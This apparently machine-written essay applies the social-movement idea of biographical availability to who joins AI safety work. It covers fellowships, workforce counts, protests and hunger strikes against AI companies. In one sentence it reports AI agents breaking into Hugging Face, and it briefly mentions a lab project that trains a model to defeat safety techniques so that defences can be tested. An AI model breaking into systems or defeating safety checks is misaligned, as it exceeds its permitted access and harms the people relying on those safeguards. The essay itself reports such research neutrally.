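# Biographical availability and the cost of joining AI safety work

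## What joining AI safety means, and why movement theory asks about its cost

Biographical availability is a term from the sociology of social movements for the absence of personal constraints, such as a full-time job, a marriage or children, that may raise the costs and risks of taking part in a movement. The American sociologist Doug McAdam defined it in 1986 while trying to explain who went south for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. The idea is that many people support a cause but few do much about it, and those few may be the people with the fewest other commitments.

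AI safety work is research, policy work or advocacy, paid or unpaid, meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that escape human control and, at the extreme, human extinction. A couple of small institutes did this work in 2005, and by 2025 about 1,100 people did it full time. Many more people worry about AI than work on its safety, so McAdam's question applies in this setting too, though he did not study it. Why did these people take up the work, and how much does the low cost of joining explain?

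Technical researchers work on alignment (getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves when it could cause harm). Policy specialists draft rules and advise governments, while advocates try to persuade the public and legislators. A neighbouring field, AI ethics, focuses on bias, transparency and the power of those who deploy AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat ethics and safety as related but distinct communities, but acknowledge that this distinction doesn't accurately describe many of the people in them.

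### The routes in

A fellowship is a few months of supervised research or policy work, usually with a stipend. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists free programmes that accept people from outside the usual university and company pipelines, and reports that most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. They are still not easy to get into. Garg spent some months applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success, before comparing the projects offered by four of these programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. In policy, 74 people went through the Centre for the Governance of AI's three-month, full-time fellowship in 2025, a record according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Alumni of its programmes went on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI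 Security Institute.

A fellowship can also mean a large pay cut. Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software engineering job at Amazon, at nearly $200,000 a year, to take a Pivotal fellowship at a third of the pay (Marketplace, *Only in San Francisco*, 2026).

Other recruits go straight to a laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most capable models. The work there is close to ordinary machine learning research but has a different aim. *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes some of the advertised posts. OpenAI wanted alignment researchers to design experiments that test whether a model follows human intentions. One of Anthropic's sample projects was to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well existing defences hold up. The report also cites a LinkedIn figure that hiring demand for AI safety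 jobs rose 91% in a year, though from a low base. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Some people doubt that a job at such a company belongs on the list, since it may help the company build the thing they fear. Campos and Schiff count this among the field's ongoing tensions. Defining AI safety work by what it is meant to do includes the laboratory jobs, but leaves open whether they succeed.

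Non-profit and government posts make up the third route. METR, a non-profit that Beth Barnes started in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, tests what advanced models can do without human help. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes has complained that METR has money but cannot hire enough researchers. This shortage exists even though many applicants are rejected. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the cause is a lack of senior researchers to supervise juniors, which makes organisations hire very selectively and leaves promising candidates outside the field.

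Some people join through unpaid advocacy. Elliot Callender, another guest at the picnic, spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, has volunteers in local chapters that run mostly on their own. A commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* worried about what would happen to them when the central organisation's money ran out. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a field that has mostly played an "inside game", through jobs at laboratories, in government and at think tanks, and that adopted tactics closer to those of climate campaigners only in the past couple of years.

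None of these routes exists everywhere. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) describes able people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time but found only underfunded doctoral places and a handful of jobs. In China, the author writes, "it's more of a hobby," while people with the same concern in San Francisco, Washington or London can make a well-paid career of it.

### How many people have joined

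The latest published head-count dates from September 2025. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations that work on AI safety. He noted when each began and used their websites to estimate how many full-time equivalents each had (two half-time workers make one). He estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work, or 1,100 in all. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100. In early 2024 MATS assumed there were about 500 technical researchers, which falls between his two technical estimates. Because the MATS figure was an assumption, the evidence for the trend comes mainly from McAleese.

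He fitted an exponential curve to the technical workforce since 2010 and estimated growth of 21% a year. A straight line fit the non-technical workforce better, and he estimated its growth at roughly 30% a year.

Readers objected that the method counted too few people in some places and too many in others. One who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated its technical staff at 18, where the list had 10, and pointed out that many academics do safety research without belonging to an AI safety organisation. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that only about a quarter of that centre's 25 entries belonged. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations and used that as a proxy for the field. The figure of 1,100 is therefore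 accurate to within perhaps a few hundred as a count of people at those organisations, and could be well below the number who do AI safety work.

MATS has since paid for a more thorough attempt at a count. In spring 2026 a contractor tried to establish the headcount and spending of every organisation in the field, and described some of the difficulties in a blog post, Death Is Bad's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026). One difficulty was that the same man held senior roles at four organisations, because funders often take advisory or leadership roles in what they fund. Another was that a scholarship programme for young researchers spent only part of its effort, between 10 and 25%, on AI. The contractor expected MATS to release the totals later in the year, but McAleese's count still seems to be the most recent in print.

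The number of AI safety papers grew much faster than the number of staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers among those accepted by a set of research conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282, or 6.4%, in 2025. The number of people this represents depends heavily on who is counted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) filtered conference papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check each match. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, with 2,874 of the papers classed as purely about safety. An author of one of those safety papers may have spent a month on the subject and moved on. For McAdam's question, a recruit is someone who moves from sympathy with AI safety to spending substantial time on it, so the staff count is a better guide, even though it leaves out every volunteer.

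### Two communities

Two overlapping communities shaped the field from early on. Rationalists gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and a shared blog, LessWrong, to think more clearly, and they like to settle questions by explicit calculation. Yudkowsky had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of advanced AI; it turned to the dangers in 2005. Effective altruism, named by a group of Oxford academics in 2011, is a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and it treats career choice as part of that calculation. Campos and Schiff describe the two communities becoming more intertwined during the 2010s, with a small number of wealthy donors close to both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that such donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over the past decade.

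### Why so few sympathisers act

Concern about AI is now common. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of American voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The same voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance, so the concern may not be strong. One YouTube video funded by the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.6 million views. Sociologists call the people who are willing in principle to take part in a movement its mobilization potential, and on these figures AI safety's must be thousands of times larger than its workforce.

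The gap between belief and action persists among people who know the arguments well. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, addressed the audience of the podcast she hosts for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that came out of effective altruism. She said that many of them already believe AI could go very badly very soon, yet their plans for next year are the ones they had five years ago. She also said that she would rather work normal hours and think about having a second child, but was going to put that off to act on this belief.

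Movement researchers have not always been interested in this gap. *Social Movements*, a late-1980s survey of the field by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, recalls that before 1970 most theories traced a movement's origin to its members' psychology, such as their alienation or their sense of doing worse than some other group. On that view, the same forces that produce a movement also explain who is in it. Later researchers turned to organisations, money and political openings. One school, resource mobilization theory, treated discontent as more or less constant and used changes in resources to explain when movements rise. This was an improvement, but it did little to explain why one discontented person joins while a neighbour with the same opinions does not. McAdam and colleagues called for "bridges" between large-scale conditions and the individual.

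Micromobilization refers to the small-scale processes, in groups and between acquaintances, that bring individuals into a movement. In AI safety, this might happen through a university reading group or a friend who forwards a fellowship announcement. Whether the person then joins depends partly on the cost of participation, which McAdam defined as the time, money and energy that taking part requires. He distinguished cost from risk, meaning the legal, social, physical or other dangers a person expects from taking part.

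### The argument to be tested

Applied to AI safety, this line of thought gives an argument in five steps.

1. Personal costs decide which sympathisers act. Among people who agree about the danger, the ones who join are those who can do so without giving up much.
2. AI safety's recruits had few personal constraints. They were young, with no spouse, children or settled career to hold them back.
3. Existing networks reached them. The rationalist and effective altruist communities already connected people of this kind to one another and to the organisations that wanted them.
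4. Stipends and salaries lowered the remaining costs. Organisers in the field aim at this openly: the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page, for instance, lists "lowering barriers to entry" among the purposes of its work.
5. So low cost explains much of who joined and how fast the field grew.

The last step contains two claims that need different evidence. If low cost explains who joined, recruits should have had less to lose than sympathisers who stayed away. Explaining how fast the field grew requires a comparison between years. The number of unattached people in their twenties barely changes from one year to the next, so low cost can explain the growth only if something reduced what people gave up by joining over time, and the money is the obvious candidate.

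McAdam and those who followed him mostly studied protest, and working at a desk in Berkeley on a stipend is very different from registering voters in Mississippi. People also disagree about whether AI safety is a movement at all. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* instead calls it "a coalition of camps". In 2025, an organiser from Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, still referred in Waging Nonviolence to a *future* AI safety movement. Campos and Schiff contrast mass public movements with an "elite-led project" and place AI safety closer to the second. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* gives up on defining the community precisely.

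The theory applies whether or not AI safety counts as a social movement. It requires only a cause that a number of people share, and that each of them must decide whether to put time into. AI safety meets both conditions. McAdam and colleagues also treat the boundaries loosely, noting that scholars count lobbies such as the Sierra Club as "social movements" along with revolutions and religious sects.

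A search found no published work that applies biographical availability to AI safety. The closest is by Campos and Schiff, who compare the field with older causes such as climate change and animal welfare. They focus on strategy, framing and coalitions, and they place AI safety closest to other elite-driven efforts, like the early open-source internet community. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran on 3,467 British adults in March 2026 to measure how willing different AI harms made people to act. Biographical availability assumes people are already willing, and the theory is about which of them take part.

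## Cost and risk: from reading groups to hunger strikes

McAdam distinguishes the cost of activism (time, money and energy) from its risk (expected dangers), and either might keep a worried person at home. Participants can be fairly sure of the cost, but the dangers may never occur. Gundelach and Toubøl (2019), in *High- and Low-Risk Activism*, a study of Danes who helped refugees, quote his 1986 wording, "anticipated dangers", which include financial ones. Because risk in this sense depends on what people anticipate, it can differ between two people at the same protest.

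An activity can be high in cost and low in risk, or the reverse. Someone who spends a year at home learning machine learning without pay, in the hope of doing alignment research, bears a large cost but faces almost no danger. Signing a public letter takes a minute, but an employee who signs one that criticises the industry may face consequences at work. More than 1,000 researchers at leading laboratories signed such a letter in 2026, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

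A protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 22 February 2025 is a clearer example. Members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on building superintelligent AI, chained and padlocked the front door and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. An hour of protest would have cost them the same in either place, but refusing to move carried a much larger legal risk, and one of them later went to jail.

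Cost and risk often rise together. Gundelach and Toubøl mention that Wiltfang and McAdam found a high correlation between them in a 1991 study of the Sanctuary movement, which sheltered Central American refugees in the United States. But the same study suggests that costly and risky activism attract different people. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports that biographical availability predicted how much time an activist gave, while earlier activism was associated with a willingness to do risky things rather than costly ones. If that carries over to AI safety, freedom from a job and a family should matter more for long, safe, unpaid work than for risky protests such as sit-ins.

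### What the time would otherwise have been worth

McAdam defines cost as what an activity uses up, which leaves the opportunity cost implicit. *Micromobilization* makes it explicit by describing the costs of activism as time, energy and money that a person could have spent on something else, particularly family and work.

Forgone income matters a great deal in AI safety, because many recruits could earn a lot elsewhere. Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down Amazon for a fellowship at a third of the pay, put in the same hours as any other fellow. A fellow who came straight from a badly paid teaching assistantship might have gained money from the same stipend. On McAdam's definition, the two bore much the same cost.

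Nobody seems to have measured AI safety activities on these scales, so the grades below are rough judgements.

| Activity | Cost in time, money and energy | Risk | Opportunity cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading group | Low: an evening a week | Almost none | Some leisure |
| Signing a public letter | Almost none | Low for outsiders, higher for employees of the companies concerned | None |
| A year of unpaid study | Very high | Low, though it may lead to no job | A year's wages |
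| Fellowship | High: some months, often full time, usually with a stipend | Low, though it may lead to no job | The gap between the stipend and other pay, which for a student may be nothing |
| Laboratory job | High: full time, with a salary | Low in law; some disapproval from people who think the work speeds up AI | Often nothing in pay |
| Volunteering for PauseAI | Anything from an hour a month to most evenings | Low, since the group forbids illegal acts | Leisure, or paid hours |
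| Blocking a laboratory's entrance | Low on the day, high if a trial follows | Arrest, conviction, jail | Lost wages and time with family |
| Hunger strike | Very high: days or weeks of full-time presence | Serious illness or death | Wages and ordinary life for as long as it lasts |

The paid activities are costly but fairly safe. Money can make up for the cost of working on alignment for a year. It is hard to imagine a funder openly compensating people for the risk of a criminal record, and Stop AI's members and the hunger strikers seem to have acted without being paid for it.

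### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, 45, put a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, according to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). He wanted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger of AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike when, as he later put it, his "body was beginning to shut down" (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

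Within days Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind in London, which lasted a week. He told Transformer that a brief PauseAI demonstration had frustrated him because a company can ignore people who come for a day, and that the way to put pressure on one is by "coming every day, by actually being annoying". Only a handful of people went on strike. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported three men on strike across the two cities mid-month, and Transformer also mentions activists in India. DeepMind did not respond to the strikes either.

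Trazzi's reasoning explains why anyone would choose such a demanding form of protest. If a company can ignore protests that require little sacrifice, the sacrifice is part of the message, and reducing it would weaken that message. This fits poorly with the idea that people join when joining requires less sacrifice. But it probably applies to very few people, and most of the field's work gains nothing from being painful.

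### Arrests, a trial and a week in jail

Reichstadter had come to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. Both wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow, and Stop AI grew out of that disagreement. Reichstadter left the group in August 2025 during internal disputes but still faced charges from its blockades. He, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn were due to stand trial on 21 November 2025.

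That trial was delayed. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that police had booked Reichstadter again for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, and that a judge issued a warrant for Kirchner after he missed a hearing. Kirchner, 27, vanished after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI, and as of June 2026 nobody in Stop AI had seen him. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

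Kaufmyn therefore became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, in June 2026, and faced up to a year in jail. Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for her about the dangers of advanced AI. The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed one on free speech grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, which credits cut to seven, plus 128 hours of community service in place of fines and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began serving her time on 14 August, and Democracy Now! said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI.

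The risk Kaufmyn took in February 2025 had become a cost by the summer of 2026. One sit-in led to a week in custody and the equivalent of more than three working weeks of community service, on top of the time spent on trial. She had expected worse. Before the verdict she guessed about 30 days and told Gazetteer SF that she was "not worried at all".

### What followed in 2026

Others risked arrest. On 10 August 2026, police removed and arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Stop AI members blocked the entrance later that day, and police arrested about four protesters (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*).

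Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, then began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, dates his first daily update to 23 November. Callender wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Several people fasted with him on Thanksgiving. A second protester had joined him outside the building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, and Callender talked of continuing for 40 days or more before moving to OpenAI. Callender, 22, was on day ten on 2 December, when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is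 and how open they are to drastic measures.

### Who they were

The reported ages of people at this end of the scale fall into two groups. Callender was 22 and Kirchner was 27. Kaufmyn, who had been a professor and labour organiser at City College of San Francisco before retiring, was 68 when the jury convicted her and 69 when she went to jail. One of the supporters NDTV quotes was 73.

Biographical availability fits this pattern better than youth does. A retired teacher has no employer who might dismiss her and loses no wages during a week in jail. She is closer to a student than to a 40-year-old colleague with a full timetable on the constraint that matters most here. Age matters only because people tend to have more constraints in middle age.

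Reichstadter is the exception, as a 45-year-old father of two. Like Kaufmyn, he has a long record of activism. He went on hunger strike for two weeks over climate change in April 2022, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kaufmyn had been jailed for short periods over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts. This matches what Gundelach and Toubøl found in survey answers from 1,856 Danes. A history of activism and a feeling of responsibility for refugees mattered for illegal help, such as hiding refugees from the authorities, while emotional reactions, networks and personal values best explained low-risk help, such as donating clothes.

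The British group Pull The Plug started in January 2026 and had about 300 members by the autumn, mostly aged 20 to 40. *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, follows one member, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, as she films two others unfurling a banner at a technology industry dinner. She had never taken direct action before and was the most nervous of the four people who planned the protest. The others included a former climate protester and an anti-nuclear campaigner.

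Journalists chose to write about these people, perhaps a dozen in all, and the arrest of a 69-year-old is more newsworthy than that of a 35-year-old. Nobody has published a survey of the rest, so their ages, jobs and families are unknown.

### A father on hunger strike

On the ninth day of his hunger strike, Reichstadter said the companies were endangering "my life, my family's life, all of our lives" (Wilkins, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). KQED reports that he and Kaufmyn also talked about future generations at a press conference before their trial date. In McAdam's theory, children are a constraint, but Reichstadter, a father, named his family among his reasons for going without food for a month.

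Children can be a reason both to take part and to stay away. Suppose a person takes part when the good they expect to do outweighs what they give up and the risk of harm. Having children increases the good they expect to do, because they have more to protect. It also increases what they give up and risk, because each evening away from home or night in a cell now takes something from the children as well. Which effect is larger will differ between parents and between activities.

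*Micromobilization* gives an unusually direct comparison because it describes the same person before and after having children. Before having two daughters, its author travelled long distances to demonstrations and was arrested several times for civil disobedience. Afterwards the author phoned and emailed members of Congress instead, and avoided arrest at demonstrations because jail would mean time away from the children and trouble at work. The author's convictions had not changed, but the activism became safer and less demanding. Luisa Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours podcast host, put off thinking about a second child in order to work on AI, treating a possible future child as a constraint on that work.

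I think parenthood is a real motive for acting, but too common to explain who acts. Nearly every parent who believes that AI could kill everyone has the same reason as Reichstadter, and almost none of them go on hunger strike. His fast for another cause three years earlier more likely sets him apart from other worried fathers. "Father of two" also doesn't show how much his children constrained him, since a man whose children are grown up or live elsewhere has more free evenings than a single parent of toddlers. His case shows that some parents do take this kind of action, but a single case can hardly test McAdam's claim, which is about how likely they are to do so.

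### Protest and the paid field

The largest AI safety protests are still small. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that nearly 200 people marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, and quotes the organiser, Trazzi, calling it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". About 400 joined a second march on 11 July, though Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports that some of them were protesting about rents, job losses or the environment. Stop AI's own events in the summer of 2026 drew about 20 people.

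McAleese estimated that the paid field had 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, and it has probably grown since. Comparing headcounts understates the gap between the paid field and the July march, the field's largest protest. If each of the 400 marchers gave five hours, the march took 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year, so the paid field supplies more than a thousand times as much labour each year. Regular volunteers would narrow the gap only slightly, since 500 people giving two hours a week each would amount to about 26 full-time workers.

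We can't conclude from this comparison that pay made the difference, because the paid jobs and the protests differ in much more than pay. Most of the jobs are legal, respectable and good for a career, while a blockade is none of these. Among the Danish respondents, 81% had liked or shared a post, but only 2 to 7% had done any one high-risk activity, and none of these activities was a paid job. A movement's riskiest activities attract few people whether or not there are paid jobs elsewhere.

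Some people also stay away because they dislike protesting or think it does harm. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that the people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters", drift towards more popular complaints about technology, and make real public support look manufactured. Making marches easier or safer to attend would not bring in someone who accepts this argument.

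Older movements drew large crowds without paying anyone. *Micromobilization* describes a 1980s Dutch study in which 74% of the people surveyed opposed the deployment of cruise missiles and 4% went to a large demonstration against it. If AI safety marches had drawn worried American voters at that rate, millions would have come instead of hundreds. Since the older movements didn't pay people either, lack of pay can't explain the difference. More plausible reasons are that voters rank AI low among their concerns and that few of them know anyone who is going.

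The size of the paid field is also a poor measure of how many people want to work in it. Funders and employers limit the number of posts and reject many applicants, whereas anyone can join a march. A better test of the effect of pay would keep the activity the same and vary only the money, for instance by comparing who accepts the same fellowship at two different stipends.

Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI suggest that something other than cost can drive recruitment. They doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and reached 681 in the September week when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Volunteering took no less time or risk that week than it had in June. Signing up is easy, and some of the 681 may never have come to a meeting. But Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said that many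 existing volunteers had also suddenly decided to give far more of their time.

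## Biographical availability: the idea and the evidence for it

The demands and risks of activism depend partly on the activity and partly on the person, and biographical availability is about the person. Beyerlein and Hipp (2006), in *A two-stage model for a two-stage process*, describe available people as having fewer obligations, competing commitments and relationships that pull them away from a movement.

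### The four usual measures

Researchers seldom measure constraints directly. Most use marriage, children, employment and age as stand-ins, because surveys collect these anyway.

Marriage takes time, since a spouse expects some evenings and weekends together. It also adds to the risk, because an arrest or injury leaves the other partner to run the household alone, perhaps on one income. A spouse can also object, especially to anything dangerous.

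Children make similar demands, and small children make the most. The prediction is less certain for children than for marriage, because children can also be a reason to act, as they were for Guido Reichstadter on his hunger strike.

A job takes up the working day, and an employee who is arrested at a protest may lose pay or fall out with the boss. The risk is greatest for people whose employer is the target of the protest, such as civil servants who protest against the government or engineers at an AI company that protesters want to shut down. Some researchers expect academics and the self-employed to be more available than other workers, because they control their own hours and have less to fear from a boss.

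Age is a proxy for the other three, since middle-aged people tend to have the most constraints. So activism should be high among the young, fall towards middle age and rise again afterwards.

All four measures are rough. A woman whose husband runs the local PauseAI chapter counts as married, although her marriage probably makes activism easier. A part-time nurse on rotating shifts may find it harder to get away than a full-time lecturer. Errors like these tend to hide the effect of the real constraints, and Beyerlein and Hipp expected that direct measures of hours, lost income and family disapproval would have shown stronger effects.

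### Willingness, free time and money

Being available is different from being willing. A student with an empty summer may think the fear of AI is silly, and a father of three may badly want to help but have no time. The two affect each other, though, because people who can't see how to fit something into their lives may never seriously consider it. The main question in the evidence is whether constraints work this way, by making people unwilling.

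Free time is only part of availability. An unemployed person has plenty of time but may fear that a criminal record would make it harder to find work. Someone with a demanding job may have little spare time but no family obligations.

Having money is different from having few constraints. A well-paid manager with a family has money but many constraints, while a student may have neither. Money can ease some constraints, for instance by paying for childcare, but it can't remove others, such as a spouse's objections. In Beyerlein and Hipp's data, household income made almost no difference to whether people were willing to protest or had protested, with the other factors in their model held constant.

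Sociologists also use "structural availability" to mean having networks that connect a person to opportunities to take part. Someone with no such ties might be free to join a fellowship but never hear of one.

### Freedom Summer

The Black organisers who planned Freedom Summer had been working in Mississippi since 1961 but had registered few voters in the face of violence. With some reluctance, they decided to bring in about a thousand mostly white students from Northern universities. They recruited at places such as Stanford, Harvard and Princeton because students there had connections that would draw publicity and put pressure on the federal government, according to Contretemps' *Compte-rendu : "Freedom Summer. Luttes pour les droits civiques", de Doug McAdam*, a French review of McAdam's book.

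The project asked a lot of its volunteers. Each applicant filled in a four-page form and had an interview with a civil rights worker, as The Harvard Crimson's *Training for Freedom* reported that spring. In the Mississippi Summer Project's *Memo to Accepted Applicants*, organisers told them to have bond money ready, usually around $500 per arrest, or roughly $5,000 today. The organisers also wrote that they were "absolutely broke" and that their own workers were going without food, and they asked volunteers to help raise funds. The project was in no position to pay wages. Many volunteers lodged with local Black families, who took a risk by hosting them.

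The danger was clear before most of them arrived. Three civil rights workers disappeared during the June training sessions and were later found murdered. Contretemps reports that by the end of the summer, four participants had been killed and 80 beaten, and there had been a thousand arrests.

McAdam found the application forms in an archive in Atlanta. They included 720 from people who went to Mississippi and 241 from people who withdrew, or about one applicant in four. He could therefore study people who had said they would take part in something dangerous and then did not, which is unusual in research on activism. Applicants filled in the forms before the summer, so what happened in Mississippi can't have influenced their answers.

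In his 1986 article, McAdam reported three main differences. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. He concluded that strong agreement with a movement's values makes a person inclined to act, but that earlier activism and supportive networks pull the person into acting.

Personal constraints didn't separate the two groups as his theory predicted. As Beyerlein and Hipp summarise his results, applicants were more likely to go if they were married or had full-time jobs. Applicants over 22 were also more likely to go than those aged 18 to 21. When McAdam added the constraints into a single score, that score had no significant effect.

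The age result may have a simple explanation. Younger students often depended on their parents' money, and parents who feared for them could threaten to withhold it. But it is odd that people with a spouse or a job were more likely to spend a summer in Mississippi.

One possible reason is that the applicants were self-selected. Suppose that commitment to the cause runs from 1 to 10, with equal numbers of people at each score, and that people apply when their commitment outweighs what they would have to give up. Unattached people apply if they score 4 or more, and married people with jobs apply only if they score 8 or more. Seven in ten unattached people would then apply, with an average score of 7, compared with three in ten married workers, with an average score of 9. If commitment decides which applicants follow through, the married workers will turn up more reliably, even though marriage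 and work kept most people like them from applying.

Nobody has shown that this happened in 1964. But it could produce the pattern McAdam found, so we can't tell from comparing applicants whether constraints affected who applied. Comparing people who accepted an AI safety fellowship with people who turned one down would have the same problem.

McAdam saw this difficulty, but he had no information about people who never applied, so he compared the applicants with Americans in general and found them considerably freer of personal constraints. The theory predicts this, but the organisers' recruiting could also explain it. They recruited at universities for a campaign held in the summer holidays, so most applicants would have been young and unmarried even if constraints had deterred nobody.

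### The same result in other movements

Later researchers mostly failed to find an effect of constraints in other campaigns. Wiltfang and McAdam's 1991 study of the Sanctuary movement compared members who did costly or risky things with members who did not. Neither marriage nor parenthood distinguished the two groups, and members with children living at home were more likely to do something risky. Unemployed members did no more than those with full-time jobs. Older members, however, did less of the time-consuming work.

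In *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism*, Nepstad and Smith (1999) studied Nicaragua Exchange, which sent American volunteers to help with the harvest in Nicaragua in the 1980s. As in Freedom Summer, some applicants went and others dropped out. Applicants with the least flexible jobs were more likely to go than those with the most flexible ones, and the youngest and oldest applicants tended to drop out. Nepstad and Smith had no data on marriage or children. They confirmed that personal ties mattered, but argued that McAdam's model pays too little attention to people's ability to get around obstacles. Someone with rigid hours who badly wants to go can save up leave, swap shifts or resign, and may have done so before applying.

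Beyerlein and Hipp list three more studies with similar results, which covered a local campaign against a hazardous waste facility, the American anti-hunger group Bread for the World, and the Bern Declaration, a Swiss solidarity organisation. The Danish refugee activists whom Gundelach and Toubøl surveyed fit the pattern too, since age, parenthood and full-time work had no significant relation to how many low-risk or high-risk activities they did. The table gives the results for each campaign, with a dash where the researchers did not test a measure or Beyerlein and Hipp do not report a result.

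| Campaign | People compared | Marriage | Children | Employment | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom Summer | Applicants who went or withdrew | Married more likely to go | – | Full-time workers more likely to go | Over-22s more likely to go |
| Sanctuary | Members who did more or less | No difference | Those with children at home took more risks | Unemployed no more active | Older members did less costly work |
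| Nicaragua Exchange | Applicants who went or withdrew | – | – | Least flexible jobs more likely to go | Middle-aged least likely to drop out |
| Hazardous waste campaign | Members who did more or less | No difference | No difference | No difference | – |
| Bread for the World | Members who did more or less | No difference | No difference | – | No difference |
| Bern Declaration | Members who did more or less | – | – | Longer paid hours, more involvement | No difference |
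| Danish refugee solidarity | Members who did more or less | – | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Only the age result for Sanctuary comes close to what the theory predicts. A single study may find nothing because it is too small, but Beyerlein and Hipp thought this unlikely to explain so many null results. They pointed instead to the samples, which included only people who had already joined the organisation or applied to the campaign and so left out anyone whose constraints had kept them from getting that far.

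Two small studies seem to contradict the table, because sympathisers in them gave personal constraints as their reason for not taking part. Beyerlein and Hipp noted that the researchers counted anyone who agreed with the movement's goals as a sympathiser. Many of these sympathisers may never have been willing to do what the movement asked.

### Where constraints have their effect

In 1987, the Dutch sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema argued that people join a movement in steps. A person first becomes part of the movement's mobilization potential by accepting its goals and tactics, and only then can move from willingness to action. Beyerlein and Hipp used this two-stage model to ask at which stage constraints matter.

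The study used responses from 1,332 adults in the 1996 General Social Survey, a national survey of the United States. One question asked whether people would go on a march or demonstration against a government action they strongly opposed, with four answers ranging from "definitely would" to "definitely would not". Another asked whether they had gone on one in the past five years, and about 9% had.

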